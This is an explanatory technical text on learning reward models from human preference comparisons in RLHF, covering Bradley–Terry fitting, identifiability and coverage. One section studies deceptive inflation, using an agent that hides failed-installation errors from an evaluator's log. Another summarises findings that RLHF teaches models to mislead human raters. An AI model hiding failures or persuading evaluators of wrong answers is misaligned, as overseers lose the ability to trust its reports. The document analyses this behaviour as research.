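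Knox and colleagues tested how often this matters by comparing two uses of the learned function. One treated it as a reward and trained a policy on it, and the other took the highest-scoring action in each state, which a constant error doesn't affect. In 1,080 runs on small grids, performance differed in only 75, and in 73 of these the total for the best loop correctly predicted which method would do better. Including segments that continue after the task has ended, when all rewards are zero, reduced the error but didn't remove it. The result helps explain why partial return works well in practice despite describing people poorly, but Knox and colleagues warn against relying on it, because the bias towards or against finishing the task is common and arbitrary.

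Marklund and Van Roy show that the agent may also learn the wrong preferences in the opposite case, when people judge by partial return and the developer assumes regret. On the grid, people who counted only points would be equally likely to choose a step in any direction, so a developer who assumed regret would conclude that all directions are equally good. Bootstrapped return avoids this problem because it includes partial return as the special case V = 0.

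### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

So far, the evaluator has seen everything in the segment. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that assumption. In their model a trajectory τ produces observations o = O(τ), and the evaluator sees only o. The evaluator has a belief B(τ′|o), the probability they assign to each trajectory τ′ that might lie behind the observations, and judges by the expected return under that belief:

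R_obs(τ) = Σ_{τ′} B(τ′|O(τ)) R(τ′)

P(o_1 ≻ o_2) = σ( α [R_obs(τ_1) − R_obs(τ_2)] )

Here α is the precision of the evaluator's choices, and R is the return of a whole trajectory. A developer who ignores the difference between τ and o will fit R_obs and mistake it for R. Even with unlimited comparisons, training then maximises J_obs(π), the average of R_obs under the policy, instead of the true expected return J(π).

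For any trajectory, the evaluator may overestimate the return, by E⁺ = max(0, R_obs − R), or underestimate it, by E⁻ = max(0, R − R_obs). Let π* be a policy that is truly optimal and π_obs one that maximises J_obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways for π_obs to go wrong:

- Deceptive inflation: π_obs has a higher average overestimate than π* and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification: π_obs has a lower average underestimate than π* and a lower J.

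They prove that if π_obs is not truly optimal and π* does not maximise J_obs, at least one of these must occur. The reason is short. Averaging R_obs = R + E⁺ − E⁻ over trajectories gives

J_obs(π) = J(π) + average E⁺ − average E⁻

Compared with π*, the policy π_obs has a lower J but a higher J_obs, so either its average overestimate is higher or its average underestimate is lower. Neither definition requires intention to deceive. The result also applies to DPO, because DPO learns from the same comparisons.

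In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics chip. The evaluator sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1 point, and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent suppresses the error messages. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5.

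Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator considers the two explanations of a silent log equally likely. A silent log then appears to be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 of a visible failure.

| Policy | True expected return J | Apparent return J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
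| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates this policy by 1.5 on average. If q is the probability the evaluator assigns to a silent log concealing a failure, a silent log appears to be worth 1 − 6q, so training favors hiding errors unless q is at least 5/6, or about 83%.

More suspicion does not always solve the problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and q is 0.9. The agent should then stop after the drivers, for a true return of 1, but the silent log makes this return look like −4.4. Trying CUDA openly has a true and apparent return of −2.5, so training selects it. This is overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, mainly to show that it isn't hiding anything. In this example, if the chance of success is above zero but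 below one third, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy.

Lang and colleagues also fitted the reward using a choice model that included the evaluator's beliefs. This found the best policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed. The exception was the case in the table, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Comparisons therefore determine only an average of the rewards for these two outcomes, and a reward function that greatly favours success with errors suppressed fits the data as well as the true one.

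The method also requires the developer to know each evaluator's beliefs, which may differ. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns, provided that the comparisons would determine those returns if the beliefs were known exactly. As alternatives, they suggest letting evaluators question the model about what happened, and combining a few full inspections with many partial ones that take less effort.

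### Single responses, long answers and agent transcripts

The partial return and regret models predict the same choices when people compare two complete responses to the same prompt. Both responses start from the same state, so V*(s_0) cancels, and nothing follows them, so V*(s_k) is zero. In the running example, explanations A, B and C have regrets of 0, 1 and 2, which differ by the same amounts as their rewards.

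*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless argues for using regret with language models, because people judge a response against better ones they can imagine. But if they imagine the same ideal answer for both responses, that answer's reward also cancels out of the comparison.

The distinction also matters when people judge a single reply in the middle of a conversation. If the reply's score is a reward, training a chatbot on one reply at a time ignores later turns, a choice that Knox and colleagues describe as unexplained. If raters judge by regret, the score is an advantage, which already accounts for later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. This interpretation assumes that raters can foresee where a reply will lead. If developers instead add up the scores over many turns, a constant error in them could make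 the model prolong conversations or cut them short.

Comparing whole conversations or completed agent tasks from the same starting point avoids much of this problem, though luck can still affect the outcome. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete trajectories in its simulations for this reason, even though they make it harder to tell which step caused the result.

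Limited observation can affect a rater's judgment of even a single response. A rater can read all of a short explanation of the tides but may not know whether it is true, and a long answer may take more time to check than the rater has. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When they trained on correctness instead, accuracy rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The explanations on a question-answering task were generally unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, while evaluators on a programming task became more confident and better calibrated.

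The problem is harder with agents because raters often can't see much of their work. Lang and colleagues note that ChatGPT users could rate an answer without seeing the web pages that the model had read. Giving raters the full transcript helps only if they can get through it, and a log may run to thousands of lines. A rater who reads only the agent's final report faces the same uncertainty as the evaluator with the silent log, and the agent also wrote the report. Lang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover reports written by the agent, since it assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment and not directly on what the agent writes.

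## Fitting the reward model to comparisons

Developers have to estimate the score from the recorded choices, whatever people are assumed to be judging. For complete responses, the standard method is to find the parameters φ that maximize the probability of those choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

### The loss

Δ_i denotes the fitted reward gap in comparison i, the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss follows from maximum likelihood in three steps.

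1. The model gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(Δ_i).
2. If the n choices are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product σ(Δ_1) σ(Δ_2) … σ(Δ_n).
3. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign and dividing by n gives an average to minimise:

L(φ) = −(1/n) Σ_i log σ( r_φ(x_i, y_{w,i}) − r_φ(x_i, y_{l,i}) )

Some papers write each term in the equivalent form log(1 + e^(−Δ)). Lambert warns that the logarithm must be taken before averaging, because maximising the average probability is a different problem. Suppose A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons. The average probability of the recorded choices is 0.73 σ(Δ) + 0.27 σ(−Δ), which keeps rising as Δ grows, so maximising it would push Δ to infinity. The average log probability peaks at Δ = 0.99, where the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time.

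### Why mis-ordered pairs weigh most

The derivative of −log σ(Δ) with respect to Δ is −σ(−Δ), so the chain rule gives

∇_φ L = −(1/n) Σ_i σ(−Δ_i) [ ∇_φ r_φ(x_i, y_{w,i}) − ∇_φ r_φ(x_i, y_{l,i}) ]

A training step therefore raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The size of the change depends on the weight σ(−Δ), the probability the model gave to the opposite choice.

| Fitted gap Δ | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
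|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 4.02 | 0.98 |

A pair that the model has badly mis-ordered (Δ = −4) gets about 55 times as much weight in the gradient as one it has confidently right (Δ = 4). This helps correct the model's mistakes, but it also amplifies labeling errors, because the formula treats both cases the same way. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random reduces the weight at Δ = −4 from 0.98 to 0.24.

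Developers who collect graded preferences can use the grades to change how much weight each pair gets in training. Lambert describes how Meta subtracted a margin m from the reward gap Δ for Llama 2, making the loss −log σ(Δ − m). If raters scored two responses 5 and 2, the margin could be 3. A pair with a fitted gap of 2 then has a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.12, so training keeps widening the gap. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

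### Linear rewards and logistic regression

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(x, y) = w·f(x, y), where f(x, y) is a list of d numbers describing the response and w is a list of weights. The gap is then w·u, where u = f(x, y_w) − f(x, y_l) is the difference between the two responses' features, and the loss becomes

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ_i log σ( w·u_i )

Liu, Shi and Sun point out that this is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with feature differences as the inputs. It has no constant term, because swapping the two responses must turn a probability p into 1 − p. Adding a constant would let the model estimate a preference for whichever response came second.

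In the running example, let the first feature record whether an explanation is clear and the second whether it is correct. A has features (1, 1), B has (0, 1), and C, which is vague, has (0, 0). Setting both weights to 1 reproduces the rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A and B differ by (1, 0), so comparing them measures the weight on clarity. Comparing B with C gives a difference of (0, 1) and measures the weight on correctness.

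With fixed features, the loss is convex, so any minimum that gradient descent finds is global. With a neural network, the loss is no longer convex because the features are learned too.

### A language model with one output

The usual reward model is a language model with a different last layer. A language model computes a vector of numbers at each token of its input, with 4,096 entries for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Its output layer converts that vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace this layer with a single list of weights, often called a scalar head, that converts the vector into one number. They feed in the prompt and response together and usually use the vector at the last token, because in a left-to-right model only that vector depends on the whole text.

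The head is a linear reward like the one above, where f(x, y) is the vector. Training adjusts the head and the rest of the network together, so the model can learn new features that predict people's choices. Some of these features may be shortcuts, such as length or style. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the standard design for producing one number with no measure of uncertainty. Its alternative treats both the features and the head's weights as uncertain, with prior distributions that favour explanations using few features.

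For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of every size, up to 175 billion. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but they were less stable to train and greatly increased the compute needed for the later reinforcement learning. The final reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, but starting from ordinary GPT-3 or from the supervised model gave similar results.

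### Recovering the rewards in the tides example

Suppose people compare each pair of explanations 100 times. A beats B 73 times, B beats C 73 times and A beats C 88 times. Taken separately, the pairs give reward gaps of log(73/27) = 0.99, 0.99 and log(88/12) = 1.99. The gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so a reward model has only two free gaps to fit all three results.

Setting the gradient to zero gives one condition per response, namely that its predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A has 161 wins, B has 100 and C has 39. The gaps that satisfy this are:

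| Pair | True gap | Fitted gap | Standard error | Standard error from that pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| A and C | 2 | 1.99 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| B and C | 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The fit is close because the invented results match the true probabilities almost exactly. Real samples would vary by about the standard errors shown. Fitting all the pairs jointly reduces these errors, because comparisons with B also provide information about the gap between A and C.

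### When one response wins every time

If A wins all ten of its comparisons with B, the log-likelihood is 10 log σ(Δ), which is −3.13 at a gap Δ of 1, −0.49 at 3, −0.07 at 5 and −0.0005 at 10. It keeps rising toward zero as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximizes it and the fitted gap goes to infinity. A would win all ten comparisons 4% of the time if the true gap were 1 and 28% of the time if it were 2. With more than two responses, the same problem arises whenever one group has won every comparison against the rest.

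In most RLHF datasets, people compare each pair of responses only once, so the data for each pair favours only one response. If a network could memorise each response separately, training would widen the gap between the two scores in every pair without limit. Using the same parameters to score thousands of responses helps restrain this, because a change that widens one gap may narrow another. Large networks are flexible enough that developers usually need a further restraint.

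Regularisation adds a penalty for large values. If the penalty on the reward gap Δ is (λ/2)Δ², the estimate for ten wins out of ten solves 10 σ(−Δ) = λΔ. With λ = 1 the gap is 1.63, which predicts a win rate of 84%, and with λ = 0.1 it is 3.36, which predicts 97%. The estimate is now finite but depends heavily on λ. More data reduces this dependence. With λ = 1, 100 wins out of 100 also give a gap of 3.36. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a penalty of this kind in a system that scores coding agents' attempts at a task. When a group contains only two attempts, the system compares them once, and without the penalty the winner's lead would be infinite.

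Early stopping ends training before the gap grows large. Gradient descent on the average loss, with a step size of 1, widens the gap from zero to 2.3 after 10 steps, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. Each step is smaller than the last because the weight σ(−Δ) shrinks as the gap widens. In practice, developers watch the loss on held-out comparisons, where confident mistakes show up as large penalties. Lambert writes that developers most commonly train for one epoch, a single pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues found that further epochs quickly made InstructGPT's reward model worse on held-out data. However, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that training for more than one epoch sometimes helped.

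### Training on all the pairs from one ranking

Ouyang and colleagues cured the overfitting from shuffled pairs, described earlier, by putting all the pairs from a prompt into one update and averaging their losses. For a ranking of K responses, the loss is

L_K(φ) = −[2 / (K(K−1))] Σ_{pairs} log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) )

The factor in front makes every prompt count equally. Without it, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four, since it has 36 pairs instead of 6.

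This update changes each response's score in proportion to its actual wins minus its predicted wins. If four responses start with equal scores, each has 1.5 predicted wins from its three comparisons. The top-ranked response won all three, so its score goes up, and the bottom-ranked one won none, so its score goes down by the same amount. The update corrects each score once rather than after every comparison. Ouyang and colleagues report that this greatly improved accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons.

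Developers can instead maximise the Plackett–Luce probability of the complete ranking, as the makers of the Starling chatbots did. Zhu and colleagues showed theoretically that this estimate is more precise than one from separate pairs, and confirmed it in simulations. The advantage in the simulations was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four.

### How accurate reward models are

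A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. To see whether InstructGPT's reward model could predict the preferences of new labellers, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, rotating the groups and repeating with three random seeds. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for held-out labellers.

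The small drop suggests that most of what the model learned was shared, at least among contractors hired and instructed by one company. The model's accuracy of 72.4% was close to the 72.6% rate at which labellers agreed with each other, so it predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. The maximum accuracy could be as high as the 84% calculated earlier, because a model can learn from many people and average out their individual noise. In the tides example, with pairs drawn from the reference policy, even the true reward would predict only 76% of the labels.

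Accuracy also doesn't measure the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Doubling the rewards in the tides example to 4, 2 and 0 leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the predicted probability that A beats B from 73% to 88%. If the three pairs are equally common, the average loss rises from 0.51 to 0.61. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking not only accuracy but also calibration (whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) and what happens when developers use the model.

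Published benchmarks mostly test accuracy on cases with a more definite answer. According to Wang and colleagues, the original RewardBench became too easy, with the best models scoring above 95% by 2025. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts. In most of its tests, a model must score the one correct response higher than three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues reported a top score of 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model. It scored 98.4% at rejecting off-topic answers, 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". These figures are not comparable with InstructGPT's, because the benchmark's creators checked most of the answers for correctness, while InstructGPT's test used individual people's preferences.

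High scores do not carry over to every kind of text. On *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports, the same Skywork model's scores ranged from 30% to 68%. On some of those tests, an answer is correct only if the model ranks several reports in exactly the right order.

Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to which reward model will train the best policy. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with results in best-of-n sampling. In PPO training, however, even a high-scoring reward model could lead to significantly worse performance if it came from a different model family than the policy.

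### Where the estimate is reliable

Accuracy on held-out comparisons tests the model on the kinds of pairs that people compared, but a policy in training may produce other kinds. Zhu and colleagues analysed this problem for linear rewards with known features. They measure what the data cover with the matrix

Σ_D = (1/n) Σ_i u_i u_iᵀ

where u_i is again the difference between the features of the two responses. For any vector v, the quantity vᵀΣ_D v is the average of (v·u_i)², so it is large if people often compared responses that differ in the direction v and zero if they never did. Let w* be the true weights and ŵ the maximum-likelihood estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

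‖ŵ − w*‖_{Σ_D + λI} ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) + λB² )

The terms are:

- ‖v‖_M means √(vᵀMv), so the left-hand side counts an error heavily in well-covered directions and lightly elsewhere.
- d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. Halving the first part of the error takes four times as much data.
- δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.
- γ = σ(G) σ(−G), where G is the largest reward gap that the assumptions allow. It reflects how little a label reveals when the outcome is nearly certain. Raising G from 2 to 5 makes γ about 16 times smaller.
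- B is the greatest length that w* may have, and λ is a small positive number that gives uncovered directions some weight.
- C is a constant.

In the tides example, suppose people compare only A with B. Every difference is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so the data cover clarity but not correctness. As n grows and λ shrinks, the bound forces the error in the weight on clarity towards zero. It doesn't constrain the weight on correctness, which can still be anything up to the limit B.

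This matters when someone uses the estimate to choose responses. Zhu and colleagues prove that a greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest fitted reward, can fail no matter how much data there is. Their example has four possible responses, called P, Q, R and S here, and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
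| P | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| Q | (1, 0) | −1 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 |
| S | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between P and Q and one is between Q and R. P and Q have the same value of the first feature, which makes them both bad, so only the comparison of Q with R provides evidence about that feature's weight. The labeller picks Q over R with probability 27%. When this happens, the fitted weight is positive, and the greedy policy chooses P or Q instead of S, losing at least 1 unit of reward. More comparisons of P with Q don't help. The estimate still converges in the sense of the bound, because the single comparison of Q with R makes up a vanishing share of Σ_D as n grows. Zhu and colleagues show that the average loss stays above 0.1 for every n greater than 1.

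Their remedy is pessimism, which scores each policy by the lowest reward that any weights within the bound give it, then chooses the policy with the highest score. For linear rewards, this amounts to subtracting a penalty that grows as coverage gets worse. In the example, with rewards measured relative to R, the penalty on S shrinks as n grows, because S differs from R only in the second feature, and the comparisons of P with Q give a good estimate of that feature's weight. The penalty on P and Q does not shrink, because it depends on the first feature, so the pessimistic policy avoids them.

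The guarantee for the pessimistic policy π_PE, again with probability at least 1 − δ, is

J(π*) − J(π_PE) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) + λB² ) × ‖ (Σ_D + λI)^(−1/2) ( E_{x∼ρ}[ f(x, π*(x)) ] − v ) ‖

Here J is the true expected reward, π* is the best policy and π*(x) is its response to x. The first factor is the earlier error bound. The second measures how poorly the data cover the best policy's responses relative to a reference vector v, such as the features of a common response. Measuring relative to v is valid because only differences in reward matter. C may differ from the constant above.

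The true weights are probably among those considered, and if they are, no policy's pessimistic score is higher than its true reward. The chosen policy's pessimistic score is at least as high as that of π*. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the true reward of π* and its pessimistic score. So the data only need to cover good responses well, and can leave bad ones almost untested. In simulations of the four-response example with up to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero while the greedy policy's did not.

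Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks, and their bound for nonlinear rewards contains an extra error that more data does not remove. They suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT plays a similar role by keeping the policy near familiar responses. But Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, find that poor coverage remains a problem for RLHF with a KL penalty, and their error bounds still depend on coverage. The penalty measures distance from π_ref, not from the responses people compared, so it can substitute for pessimism only when π_ref resembles the sampling policy μ.

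Developers can also improve coverage by next asking people to compare the two responses whose feature difference the existing comparisons cover least, as Zhu and colleagues' bound suggests. Christiano and colleagues followed a similar idea, with mixed results, when they selected pairs by how much their reward models disagreed.

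## What comparisons cannot reveal about the reward

More labels and better coverage reduce the errors in a fitted reward, but even unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses would leave some properties of the reward undetermined. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons between responses to the same prompt identify only the differences between their rewards. These differences are enough to train a policy in the usual way, but not for several other uses of reward models.

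### A free constant for every prompt

Let f(x) be any function of the prompt alone, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y_1) − r′(x, y_2) = [r(x, y_1) + f(x)] − [r(x, y_2) + f(x)] = r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)

σ( r′(x, y_1) − r′(x, y_2) ) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) )

The two rewards therefore predict the same choice probabilities. Conversely, two rewards that predict the same probabilities for every pair can differ only by some f(x), because each probability corresponds to exactly one reward gap.

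The policy objective changes by a constant:

E_{y∼π}[ r′(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + f(x)

The last term is the same for every policy π, so the same policy maximises both objectives.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove both results and extend the first to rankings, where e^(f(x)) cancels from the top and bottom of each term in the Plackett–Luce formula. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by some f(x). Each family of equivalent rewards has exactly one member of the form β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], the score DPO uses. Adding a nonzero f(x) to that member would multiply every probability π(y|x) by e^(f(x)/β), so the probabilities would no longer sum to 1.

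### Where the constant matters

Suppose a second prompt asks how high the tide will be in Dover at noon tomorrow, which the model has no way of knowing. Response D is a guess with a warning, and E is a confident guess. Two reward models score the responses as follows:

| Prompt | Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the sea has tides | A | 2 | 2 |
| Why the sea has tides | B | 1 | 1 |
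| Why the sea has tides | C | 0 | 0 |
| Tomorrow's tide in Dover | D | −1 | 3 |
| Tomorrow's tide in Dover | E | −2 | 2 |

Both models predict that 73.1% of people will choose A over B and D over E, and both lead to the same trained policy. But a developer who selects the highest-scoring answer from a pool of answers to different prompts would pick A with Model 1 and D with Model 2. Comparisons between answers to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues tested with simulated annotators, would determine whether A or D has the higher reward. Only one constant, shared by all the prompts, would remain undetermined.

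Fixed thresholds have the same problem. A chatbot that shows only responses scoring above 0.5 would hide D and E with Model 1 and show both with Model 2. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) considers a policy that must serve a target population while guaranteeing a protected group minimum welfare. Adding a constant to the group's rewards could make a policy appear to meet the minimum when it does not, so the analysis needs an explicit identifiability assumption.

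The constant also affects non-linear ways of combining reward models. Suppose one model gives responses A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 0.5. A cautious developer who uses the lower of each response's two scores gets 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and chooses B. Adding 3 to both of the second model's scores doesn't change the human choices it predicts, but the lower scores become 2 for A and 1 for B, so the developer chooses A. The average favours A in both cases, because the added constant raises both responses' averages equally.

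Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran into this when combining reward models to reduce reward hacking. They added a small penalty to the reward model's loss:

η E[ ( r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l) )² ]

With one pair per prompt, the penalty centres the two scores on zero without changing the gap between them. This makes the models' scores comparable, but it doesn't show whether either response is any good. D and E would get 0.5 and −0.5, as would A and B if they were the only pair for their prompt. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need this penalty.

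Reward models trained on real data also differ in the gaps they assign between responses. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 models of each size for each task, varying only the random seeds. The smallest summarisation models averaged 65.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. But two models with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt never changes which response scores highest, so it can't explain this difference, and the finite data had left some of the gaps uncertain.

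### Giving zero a meaning

One solution is to measure every response against a reference response to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference y_0. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of this is σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_0) ), and f(x) cancels. They train the policy on the logarithm of that probability:

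u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_0) )

The subtraction is essential because the logarithm of σ is not linear. Without it, the transformed rewards of A and C in the tides example would be 0.57 apart. Subtracting 5 from all the original rewards would increase the gap to 1.96, although people's preferences would be the same.

The transformation also changes how rewards for different qualities add up. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities, while another beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The sums of their ordinary Bradley–Terry rewards are equal. The transformed rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 and 0.45 and favours the first response. If the two judgements are independent, this product is the probability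 that a response beats the reference on both qualities. In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed sum did better than the plain one at every strength of the KL penalty, as judged by other models. The developer still has to choose the reference. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" for harmlessness, and for helpfulness they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the original model's scores on each prompt.

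Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, instead let labellers reject every response. If rejection has a reward of 0, the probability of choosing response i is

P(i) = e^(R_i) / ( 1 + Σ_j e^(R_j) )

and R_i = log [ P(i) / P(reject) ]. Suppose that labellers reject responses whose latent reward is below about 0.5, and that Model 1 has the right rewards. Measured from this threshold, A and B score 1.5 and 0.5, while D and E score −1.5 and −2.5. Labellers would then reject both A and B 14% of the time, but both D and E 77% of the time. Ordinary comparisons would look the same for the two pairs.

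This zero is specific to each prompt, because people may demand more from a factual answer than from a poem. It also depends on keeping the rejections in their natural proportion. Discarding half of them to balance the dataset would raise every fitted reward by log 2, or 0.69. Rho and Lee tested the method on a film-review task. Standard best-of-n sampling selected more than twice as many unacceptable responses at n = 32 as at n = 1. A version that could decline to answer reduced such failures by 70%. Rho and Lee point out that HelpSteer2-Preference already had a label for cases where neither response was valid, but its developers removed those cases from the data.

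### Normalising before training

Developers usually normalise a reward model to keep training stable. If f(x) were 1,000, every response to prompt x would receive a reward of about 1,000, and a simple policy-gradient method would raise the probability of whatever it sampled. The errors would average out eventually, but the updates would be very noisy. Subtracting a baseline, such as a learned value for the prompt or the average score of several responses to it, reduces the noise without changing the best policy.

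Ziegler and colleagues normalised the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original language model. They wanted to keep the scale consistent across training because the online version retrained the reward model repeatedly. In the tides example, the reward has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.7 under π_ref, so the normalised reward is (r − 0.9)/0.7, and rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.57, 0.14 and −1.29.

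For InstructGPT, OpenAI only shifted the scores, so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. A positive score then means that a response beats the average demonstration's score. Neither method removes f(x), because each subtracts the same number for every prompt. If the reward model scores responses to the Dover prompt 4 points too high relative to responses to the tides prompt, they will still be 4 points too high after the shift. Subtracting the score of a demonstration written for the same prompt would remove the error.

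### The unit of reward

Doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β:

E[ 2r ] − β KL = 2 ( E[ r ] − (β/2) KL )

Multiplying an objective by 2 doesn't change which policy maximises it. The next section derives the formula for that policy. For the tides example it gives:

| Rewards of A, B and C | β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
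| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| 1.57, 0.14, −1.29 | 1 | 59% | 36% | 5% |

The last row shows that Ziegler and colleagues' normalisation changes the effective β. Dividing the reward by 0.7 has the same effect as reducing β from 1 to 0.7. A β of 0.1 in one paper therefore can't be compared with a β of 0.1 in another unless their rewards have the same unit.

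Fixing people's precision in advance does give Bradley–Terry rewards a unit, as described earlier, but dividing by the standard deviation removes it.

Developers can avoid the problem by choosing how far the policy should move from the original model and adjusting β to match. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments because runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances. After each batch, they raised β if the KL divergence was above the target and lowered it if it was below, by at most 2% at a time. If someone doubled all the rewards, this procedure would eventually double β too and arrive at the same policy.

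If the model also has to learn the amount of noise, comparisons again cannot determine the unit of reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a Thurstone-style model in which each response has a mean reward r and its own standard deviation s, meant to capture disagreement between people. Multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

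They prove that two absolute labels per response solve the problem. Each label records whether the response's quality, including the noise, reaches one of two thresholds, τ_1 < τ_2. Let q_1 and q_2 be the probabilities of reaching them, and let z_k = Φ^(−1)(q_k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Then

s = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (z_1 − z_2) and r = τ_1 + s z_1

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If a response reaches the first 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time, then r = 1 and s = 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, r is still 1 but s is 2. Fang and colleagues found that adding such labels improved results on four datasets where people's preferences differed. However, they took the labels from other reward models and AI judges, so the zero and the unit came from those systems, not from the people who made the comparisons.

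### Rewards over several steps

Adding a constant to the reward of every reply to a given prompt is harmless in single-turn training because the policy can't influence which prompt it gets. In a conversation, the policy's replies affect which prompts come next. The impatient child from the earlier example answers a question with probability 0.4, so explaining the tides at once (worth 1) is better than asking a question first (worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8). If the reward model added 1 to the reward of every reply that follows the child's answer, comparisons between those replies would stay the same, but asking first would appear to be worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and a policy trained on the total reward would start asking.

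A different kind of change is safe. Let Φ(s) now be any function of the state that is zero once the episode has ended. Potential shaping replaces the reward with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

When these rewards are added up over n steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

R′(τ) = R(τ) + γⁿ Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0)

Over a complete episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s_0). The policy can't affect the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. On the earlier grid, setting Φ to minus the distance to the goal turns the reward of −1 per step into the optimal advantages of 0 and −2. This is why an exact advantage can replace the reward without changing the best policy.

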